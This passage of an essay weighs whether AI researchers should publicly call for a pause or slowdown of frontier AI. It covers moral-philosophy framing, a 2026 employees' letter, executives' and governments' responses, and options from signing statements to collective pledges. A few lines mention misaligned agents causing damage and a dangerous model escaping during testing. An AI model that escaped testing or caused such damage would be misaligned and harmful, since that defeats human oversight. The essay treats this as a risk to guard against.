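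Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say the professor should decline, because what matters is what he would actually do after accepting. Possibilists say he should accept, because the best course open to him is to accept and write the review. If he follows the possibilists' advice, the review won't get written. But actualism seems to let him escape an obligation by being unreliable. Jackson and Pargetter replied that he doesn't escape entirely, because he still ought to accept and write the review, even though he ought not to accept given that he won't write it.

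The case applies most directly to a researcher's own future behaviour. Suppose a researcher could help by persistently calling for a halt, but would back down after the first complaint from the press office. A public retreat might do more harm than silence. An actualist would advise this researcher not to start, while a possibilist would advise them to start and not back down. Some philosophers take a middle position, that you ought to do the best thing you can now make sure you will do. For example, the professor could agree to pay the editor a penalty if the review is late, and the researcher could arrange to speak together with two colleagues who would be hard to abandon.

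I can treat other people's refusals, unlike my own, as facts about my situation, except that my colleagues may respond to what I do. Neither side of this dispute thinks I should act as if my colleagues will speak when I know they won't. In the threshold model, the second researcher would be wrong to conclude that speaking was pointless because 98 colleagues were silent. Those colleagues would have spoken if the second researcher had. I need to predict what other people would do if I spoke, and their present silence is weak evidence of that.

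The full puzzle returns if we treat the AI safety field as a single agent. If the field tells legislators that a halt is unrealistic, and one reason is that the field won't ask for it, then the field is in the professor's position. He may be right to decline the invitation, but he shouldn't tell the editor that circumstances made the review impossible. An honest researcher would tell a legislator that a halt is unlikely, and that this is partly because researchers like themselves have not asked for one.

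### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", tested some of this. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of signatures that day and counted 1,134, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei, Nanda, Krakovna, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic soon afterwards.

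The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that society might need the option to buy time. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would require. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, this is not a call for a stop or a pause. Nanda signed because he thought having the option was "obviously good". His signing is consistent with everything he said in 2025 and does not refute his prediction about 50 employees asking everyone to stop.

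The comments that 70 signatories left show that people with very different opinions could agree to the same wording. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather people planned one carefully than improvised it in a crisis. These differences look a lot like the genuine disagreement Nanda described.

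The signatures are also evidence that some employees hide their preferences. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267, or almost a quarter, gave their employer but not their name. They did not want to be identified as supporting a mild request, even though in some cases their own chief executive had signed it. One anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that many people outside the companies still suspect that talk of AI's capabilities is marketing, while people inside are debating whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or in four.

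Soares thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but that it still played down the danger. He would have said that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's sentence but thought the word "stop" would have led far fewer people to sign. In the model's terms, the organisers chose a statement that lowered everyone's threshold. They also collected more than a thousand names before publishing any, so nobody had to go first in public. Both choices are good ways to start a cascade, but they make it harder to learn how many people would sign something stronger.

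The later signatures are less encouraging for the threshold model. Once a thousand names were public, anyone who had been waiting for company could join safely. The total reached 1,224 by the following day and a little over 1,300 by October, an increase of about 15%. By Andrew Trask's rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, first-day signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Some employees who didn't sign may never have heard from the organisers, and many do jobs far from research. But if most of the remaining staff had secretly agreed and been waiting for others to move, I would expect far more to have signed.

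### Whether agreement is enough

Several signatories hoped the letter would create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Readers of a public list learn what others think, as they could from a private poll, but they also know that everyone else has seen the list. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave creating common knowledge as his reason for signing. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that people in China, the United States and the various companies can coordinate once they all see that the others want to slow down too.

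This may be too hopeful. It is true if each company would most like everyone to slow down together and keeps racing only because it doubts the others. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and reassurance can solve it. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a harder game, in which each company would most like to carry on while the others stop. Learning that the others are willing to stop then makes cheating more tempting, so the companies need inspectors and penalties as well as common knowledge. The four companies with the most signatories were also all American, so the letter did little to show either country what researchers in the other think.

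### The chiefs join in

In 2025 Nanda argued that statements by staff would not matter, partly because company chiefs were silent. That silence ended in September 2026. In a post about his resignation, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence. The post drew more than 70 million views, according to The New Indian Express. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

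A few days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He was worried that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, and warned that within six to twelve months misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. He proposed three steps:

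1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

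The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei said he did not mean halting training or technical progress. Other technology executives responded within days. Most of the positions below come from Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

| Who | Response |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, promised to admit evaluators too, and said that pacing does not mean stopping |
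| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Wrote "Dario is right" |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Said each company should make its own models safe at its own pace |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Said market forces were enough and no new laws were necessary |

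Even the supporters meant different things. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not stop a dangerous model from escaping during testing.

The order of events fits Soares's prediction that leaders would find it easier to speak after their staff had. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's first step also looks like the behaviour of someone with a low threshold who was waiting for a rival to move. But Amodei had signed the July letter himself, and he cited the speed of progress and the hack, which had alarmed everyone at about the same time. When people all speak after the same frightening event, their statements can look like a cascade even if nobody influenced anyone else.

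In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points to a less flattering explanation, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. His suspicion is a problem for Soares's argument even if Amodei is sincere, because a legislator who thinks a warning is a sales pitch will discount it. That legislator may listen more to an employee who has resigned than to a chief executive still running the company.

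### What the governments did with the signal

By the end of September, policymakers could no longer say that nobody inside the companies had warned them. Visible agreement among the people building AI had gone from unlikely to largely achieved for the milder demand of a coordinated slowdown, although Zuckerberg and Huang dissented. If the first figure in the chain is now 100% for a slowdown and the others are unchanged, the chance of a slowdown by this route is 10% × 30% = 3%. The chance is still low because of the last two links, which researchers could not control.

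President Trump refused to slow down, the companies signed a promise to police themselves, and the talks with Beijing produced no limits. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Readers of *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had disagreed from the start about whether Washington would listen. One who sometimes talks to policymakers found such letters extremely useful, because officials know they don't understand the subject and a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting. Another compared the signatories to the physicists who helped build nuclear weapons and petitioned against their use, but had little say over it.

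The events of autumn 2026 support the second reader's view, but only weakly, because governments are slow. Suppose you initially saw a 50% chance that Washington would eventually respond to visible expert agreement. If a responsive government had a 20% chance of acting within three months and an unresponsive one a 2% chance, three months without action should lower your estimate only to about 45%. An outright refusal by the president is stronger evidence. If you think a refusal was 30% likely from a responsive government and 70% likely from an unresponsive one, it should lower your estimate from 50% to 30%.

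The US government can also act without waiting for experts to agree. Fortune (2026) reports that before the July letter appeared, officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model and restrict access to parts of it. A pause that began after officials saw a dangerous capability for themselves would depend little on what researchers had said, so researchers' silence would not have prevented it.

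The events provide the least evidence about China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. But Amodei had also called for tighter restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Washington has not proposed that both countries stop on equal terms, and the hostile reply to Amodei's offer doesn't show how Beijing would respond if it did.

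The campaigners' argument was a good criticism of researchers who privately wanted a slowdown in 2025 and said nothing. It is weaker against them now, because one more researcher asking for a slowdown adds a name to a list of more than 1,300. But very few people inside the companies have publicly asked for everyone, including their own employer, to stop. A company researcher who believes in a global pause and stays quiet may therefore still be the person whose silence keeps others from speaking, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

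## Choose an act between silence and a campaign

A researcher who worries about being the missing voice can choose from several acts smaller than organising marches. Most of them avoid at least one of the objections that keep in-principle supporters out of campaigns. They range from a single sentence to an act that could lose someone their job.

### State a preference

In October 2023, Leahy and Gabe wrote that the "loudest silence" about stopping AI came from Paul Christiano. At almost the same time, Christiano published his view of a pause in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He recommended responsible scaling policies followed by regulation, and thought a very good version, with international coordination, might cut catastrophic risk tenfold. If the world were united on reducing that risk, he wrote, it could cut it significantly further with a global, lasting and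 well-enforced pause that also covered some computing hardware. But the world was not united, the pause would have major downsides, and he didn't want it to be the only option.

One reader wanted the part about the pause "shouted from the rooftops", fearing that the public would otherwise take "responsible scaling" to mean that pushing ahead was as safe as possible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and comments in a personal capacity, disagreed. He thought a good enough pause would solve the problem, which was more than Christiano had claimed, and he wanted people to proclaim the danger loudly. But he thought that making experts proclaim the ideal solution was a kind of purity test that had hurt other causes. He compared it to expecting every climate scientist to endorse the idea that ending capitalism would solve climate change. He thought that idea was true,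 but that saying it wouldn't help because there are much more effective ways to deal with the climate than starting a communist revolution.

Another reader replied that saying a policy would work is different from proposing it. An expert can write "if this happened, it would solve the problem" and, in the same statement, "the policy we think is most likely to work in practice is something else". The reader also disliked the comparison of a pause to a revolution, arguing that a successful pause would be the most effective response to AI risk, while even a successful revolution wouldn't be the best way to fix the climate.

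The reader came to accept that this is a lot of nuance for the general public, and then asked only that it be included in every detailed document, such as companies' scaling policies and proposals for regulation, and left off the bumper stickers. Everyone with real influence on policy would then know that many experts consider a good pause ideal but doubt whether anyone can achieve it in the right form. Somebody similarly asked Karnofsky for his line about pausing now if it were up to him to go at the top of the Alignment Research Center's post on scaling policies.

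The narrower request seems right to me. Hubinger worries about slogans, but an official reading a ten-page proposal can understand two sentences, as Christiano's post shows. The request applies only to people who hold the view, so someone who expects governments to botch a pause should write that instead.

In 2025, Buteau and Bagiński suggested that staff at AI companies could say a saner world would coordinate not to build AI that threatens humanity's existence, at least until people know how to build it safely. Staff worried about their standing could leave out any remark about the current approach being insane. In the discussion that followed, one of the two shortened the message to say that a coordinated stop would be far better than the current path because the current path risks extinction. Experts could leave the timing to others. Policymakers can judge for themselves whether a demand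 is premature, but they may not know whether experts would support or oppose a politician who raised the subject.

This kind of statement contains no forecast, so the objection that a pause won't happen doesn't apply to it. It also gives no date, so it can hardly turn out to be a false alarm. People can make it even if they doubt that the policy would be carried out well. One participant in Buteau and Bagiński's discussion thought a ban on dangerous superintelligence would be very hard to implement well, but was happy to say publicly that they favoured a well-implemented one. The statement is also short enough to serve as the friendly aside that Soares wanted researchers to make in interviews.

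The main drawback is that colleagues or the press office may object, as Nanda described. The signal is also fairly weak, because a person can state a preference and change nothing else. But anyone who already writes or speaks about AI policy can do it without giving up other work.

### Sign a statement

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is a single sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

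A person who signs the 2023 statement agrees with how it ranks dangers but doesn't endorse any particular remedy. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it and kept building more powerful models. Someone who thinks the best hope is for a careful company to win the race can sign it honestly.

The 2025 statement names a policy, so fewer people can sign it. It has no expiry date, which addresses Karnofsky's fear of a temporary ban that ends with a sudden jump. But it doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, whether it would cover chips, or how anyone would know that a system in training was about to become superintelligent. Its target is also narrower than a general pause, so the OpenAI employee who opposed pausing AI but would happily ban dangerous superintelligence in advance could sign it without changing their mind.

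Signing either statement obliges a person to stand by its words, but not to campaign, resign or stop work. If a legislator asks someone who signed the 2025 statement whether Congress should pass such a prohibition, answering "not really" would be inconsistent with having signed.

Signatories who want more than a letter calls for can sometimes say so beside their names. "Pacing the Frontier" requested only the tools for slowing down, but Leo Gao of OpenAI added, as Axios reports, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. Such comments keep signatories from seeming to want less than they do, although most people who hear about a letter learn only how many signed it.

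Signing an open letter suits people who would be nervous about speaking alone. It takes a few minutes, so the time lost from other work is hardly an objection. The risk of backlash could still be a reason not to sign, as the quarrels over the 2023 pause letter showed.

### Ask companies to promise to stop if others do

Stop The AI Race (2026), a protest group, has asked each company chief to commit publicly to stop developing frontier models if every other laboratory in the world credibly does the same, with independent auditors checking. Such a promise would satisfy most people who fear a unilateral pause, since nobody would give up a lead.

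The group first put the request to Demis Hassabis in September 2025, during a protest at Google DeepMind. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would be open to a conditional pause but that international coordination was a key bottleneck. On 21 March protesters marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask for the same commitment. A later copy of Stop The AI Race's event page lists 189 people as having attended.

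Anthropic's position was less clear. The organisers quoted Amodei as saying at Davos that, if coordination were possible, he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) reported that the company had expressed interest but that its new scaling policy stopped short of an explicit commitment. According to *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026), a post by the march's organiser, Anthropic had just removed a commitment to pause from that policy. The written policy had therefore weakened even as the company's chief executive sounded more willing to pause. Trazzi's group later complained that chief executives who say they "expect" to slow down haven't committed to anything.

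Scott Alexander thought the request was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protests would mostly raise awareness. The promise would commit a company to little, because a single refusal anywhere would release everyone who had made it. That makes a refusal more informative than an agreement. A company that won't promise to stop even if all its rivals stop may not want to stop. It could have better reasons, such as worries about competition law or about who decides whether a rival has "credibly" stopped, but it can explain those publicly.

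When companies promise to stop if others stop, one company's caution gives the rest a reason to be cautious. OpenAI has a written rule that instead lets one company's carelessness spread to others. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework says it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

A promise also needs somebody to enforce it. A company can't easily bind itself, because its board can usually rewrite the charter and a non-profit owner can decline to act. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four arrangements for developers whose models fail tests for dangerous capabilities:

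- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions.
- They share one auditor, and all pause if any one developer's model fails.
- The law requires them to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Under all four, developers resume only when they meet safety thresholds. Danger triggers the pause here, whereas Stop The AI Race's pause depends on what other companies do, but both raise the same question about enforcement. The promise the protesters want would begin as a collective agreement with auditors and would probably need a law behind it before anyone staked a large business on it.

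People disagree about whether such a careful demand can draw a large crowd. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote after a second march in July that he wouldn't have joined one organised around the idea that AI is bad, but that this demand's elegance impressed him. Transformer doubts that hedged demands like this can rally more than a limited number of people, and thinks anger at billionaire executives reaches many more. Both could easily be right, since a conditional demand may attract the in-principle supporters who stay away from other protests, and there may not be many of them.

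### Pledge to stop work together

In May 2026, a post called *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed moving the promise from companies to their employees. Each researcher would agree to stop working on making models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier laboratory signed the same pledge. The post didn't specify either number. It was partly inspired by synthetic biologists who voluntarily stopped working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

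A researcher could walk away without resigning, by taking a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or by turning up and refusing to do anything except safety work. The plan would begin with a survey of staff on whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what would stop them. If enough were willing, a secure website would verify where each signatory worked. It would publish only a running count for each laboratory, under a disguised name, and would reveal the signatories' names only if the pledge took effect.

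This is a clever answer to the threshold problem because researchers could see that others were willing without anyone having to go first in public. But the post admits that it has no way to confirm that someone works at a company without any risk of the employer finding out.

The personal risks are much greater than those of signing a letter. Researchers who walked out against instructions could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff in China could face government scrutiny and penalties beyond dismissal. These risks are also why the pledge would mean more than a letter. Even if the pledge never took effect, a high count would show that many people would risk something to slow the race. The post argues that a low count would also help campaigners, because it would undermine the case for letting the industry regulate itself. I find this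 less convincing, because staff might stay away out of fear for their visas or distrust of the website.

The requirement for N people at every laboratory may be the biggest problem. The post lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories on its first day, and all but 18 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Even if those 18 all worked at xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, at least one of the three had no more than six. A pledge with the same supporters would therefore have failed for any N above six, though the letter may barely have reached Chinese staff. Dropping the Chinese companies would make the condition easier to meet but bring back the fear of one country stopping alone.

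One commenter raised a different doubt, that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposer thought the companies still needed their people but agreed that this kind of action might not work for much longer. If AI systems take over most of the research, a walkout will slow it less each year. The pledge therefore best suits people who do capabilities work that their employer can't yet replace and who have enough savings for a few months without pay.

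### Build the means to slow down

When company chiefs began calling for a slowdown in September 2026, a common reply was that they hadn't said what they meant. MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* (2026) quotes the commentator Ed Zitron: "Nobody has given a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means." In IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down*, a software executive said she couldn't say whether a slowdown meant an end to new models or just more regulation.

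People with technical or legal skills can help without campaigning. Engineers can work on ways to verify an agreement, and lawyers can draft laws, which can include conditions too detailed for a slogan. For example, a lawyer who fears a unilateral pause could write an American bill that starts a halt only when inspectors confirm that China has started its own. The bill might never pass, but legislators rushing to respond to an incident would have something better to copy than a moratorium on data centres.

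The means could be a speed dial, which Hastings-Woodhouse favoured over a stop button in her interview with Shapira. Suppose the computation used in the largest training run would normally grow fourfold every year, and governments cap its growth at twofold. A 64-fold increase would then take six years instead of three. If tests go badly, governments can lower the cap, and setting growth to zero would create a pause. If they then raise the cap gradually, developers can't use up a compute overhang in one jump.

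Christiano had suggested something similar in 2023. Governments could limit the growth of the "effective" computation behind frontier models, which also counts gains from more efficient methods. They could also require better protections before anyone trained a larger model, and some of these would take long enough to put in place that they would cause a temporary pause. A cap on raw computation is easier to check, but algorithms could still improve, so a twofold limit would slow progress less than the example suggests.

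A slowdown might also be easier to negotiate. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that a few extra weeks between models could hurt Chinese companies less than the American leaders, especially if the agreement let them catch up. It compares this with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Soviet Union was slightly behind in delivery systems at the start, but preferred a freeze that preserved a small American advantage to a race it might lose badly. But the same chance to catch up that would attract China would put off the United States, where Trump's stated reason for not slowing down is fear of losing the lead.

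Building any of this would take time. In June 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro proposed a partnership between laboratories, similar to nuclear weapons monitoring, but stressed that the world doesn't have "decades" to arrange it. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*, which relies on reporting by Business Insider, adds that Anthropic was asking for its leading competitors to have "systems in place" rather than for a pause.

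That distinction is why this work suits people who think a pause is premature, and why some campaigners distrust it. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* is by a writer whose main recommendation used to be "build a pause button", which had seemed impossible to object to, even for someone who thought AI wasn't dangerous yet. The writer later decided that this was most of its appeal, and that an industry trying to make everyone obsolete should be stopped. That is a good objection for someone who rejects the industry's goal, but it matters less to someone whose main fear is losing control of AI, because a treaty to stop would also need inspectors and chip records.

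### Join or fund a campaign

Joining a campaign involves less marching than people may expect. PauseAI's *AI not just coming for your job* says its chapters collect stories from people whose lives AI has changed, form coalitions with unions and parents' associations, and meet elected officials to ask for binding limits on frontier development. They also prepare days of protest, and PauseAI UK called a march in London for 21 November 2026.

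Members also have to work with people who want other things. Alexander estimated that about half the participants in the July march came from the AI safety world and half from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. He thought it basically had to work that way. Such a coalition can put more pressure on politicians, but a donor who cares only about preventing catastrophe is helping to fund a movement that may settle for something else.

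Employees of AI companies may not be welcome in every advocacy group. Elmore told Shapira that she had called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" after he joined Anthropic. But Stop The AI Race has asked company staff to march with it.

A group's demand can change after someone joins. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* described the July demand as a halt if every other major company "(and China)" did the same. In September, about a week after Amodei and Altman had asked governments to help pace AI, the group announced a march to City Hall to demand that San Francisco declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. That pause would cover only one city, and the companies could move the work elsewhere. Someone who joined in March because nobody would have to stop alone might not have wanted to take part in September. Members and donors should therefore read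 each new demand before they take part or donate again.

All the earlier objections apply to paying for or joining a campaign. Doing so makes sense for someone who still expects a net benefit after estimating the backlash and the opportunity cost, or who thinks campaigning is a duty. Someone who expects a net benefit close to zero could start with a smaller act, such as putting one sentence in a report. They could learn something from a colleague's reaction about how people would react to a protest.

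### Common mistakes

People can also choose a sensible act and then carry it out in a way that means little. One warning sign is that what they say differs from what they put in writing. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accusing technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. That doesn't really answer Bores, because a company can drop a voluntary safeguard whenever it likes.

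Individuals can do the same on a smaller scale, and they can also keep old opinions without checking them. *ai pause the case for asap* lists "the models aren't dangerous yet" among the reasons people give for waiting. This is reasonable to say once, but because it sets no threshold for danger, a person can repeat it after every incident.

A commenter under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* set a better example. In 2023 the commenter forecast that a strong international treaty would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. Using that forecast in the worked sum would reduce the value of a good pause from 30 points to 10. In March 2026, the commenter left the figures in place but added a note saying they no longer agreed with the forecast. It was about how much a treaty would help, but estimates of whether one could be won also need to be corrected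 openly when the forecaster's view changes.

| Mistake | How it shows | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Support that never appears in a policy document | Someone tells friends that a global pause would be best, but their reports and testimony ask only for audits | One sentence saying that a pause would be better, and why they are asking for something else |
| A trigger that keeps moving | Each incident turns out not to count, for a reason nobody mentioned beforehand | A written trigger that colleagues have seen |
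| A slogan the speaker would not defend | A marcher carries a sign saying "Pause AI now", then tells a reporter that America shouldn't stop before China | A longer sign, or a different march |
| A feasibility estimate that never changes | "No chance" in 2023 is still "no chance" after more than 1,000 employees ask for the means to slow down | A dated number, with a note of what has happened since |
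| Interest mistaken for a promise | Campaigners celebrate a chief executive who is "open to" a pause while the company's rules stay the same | A request for the commitment in writing |
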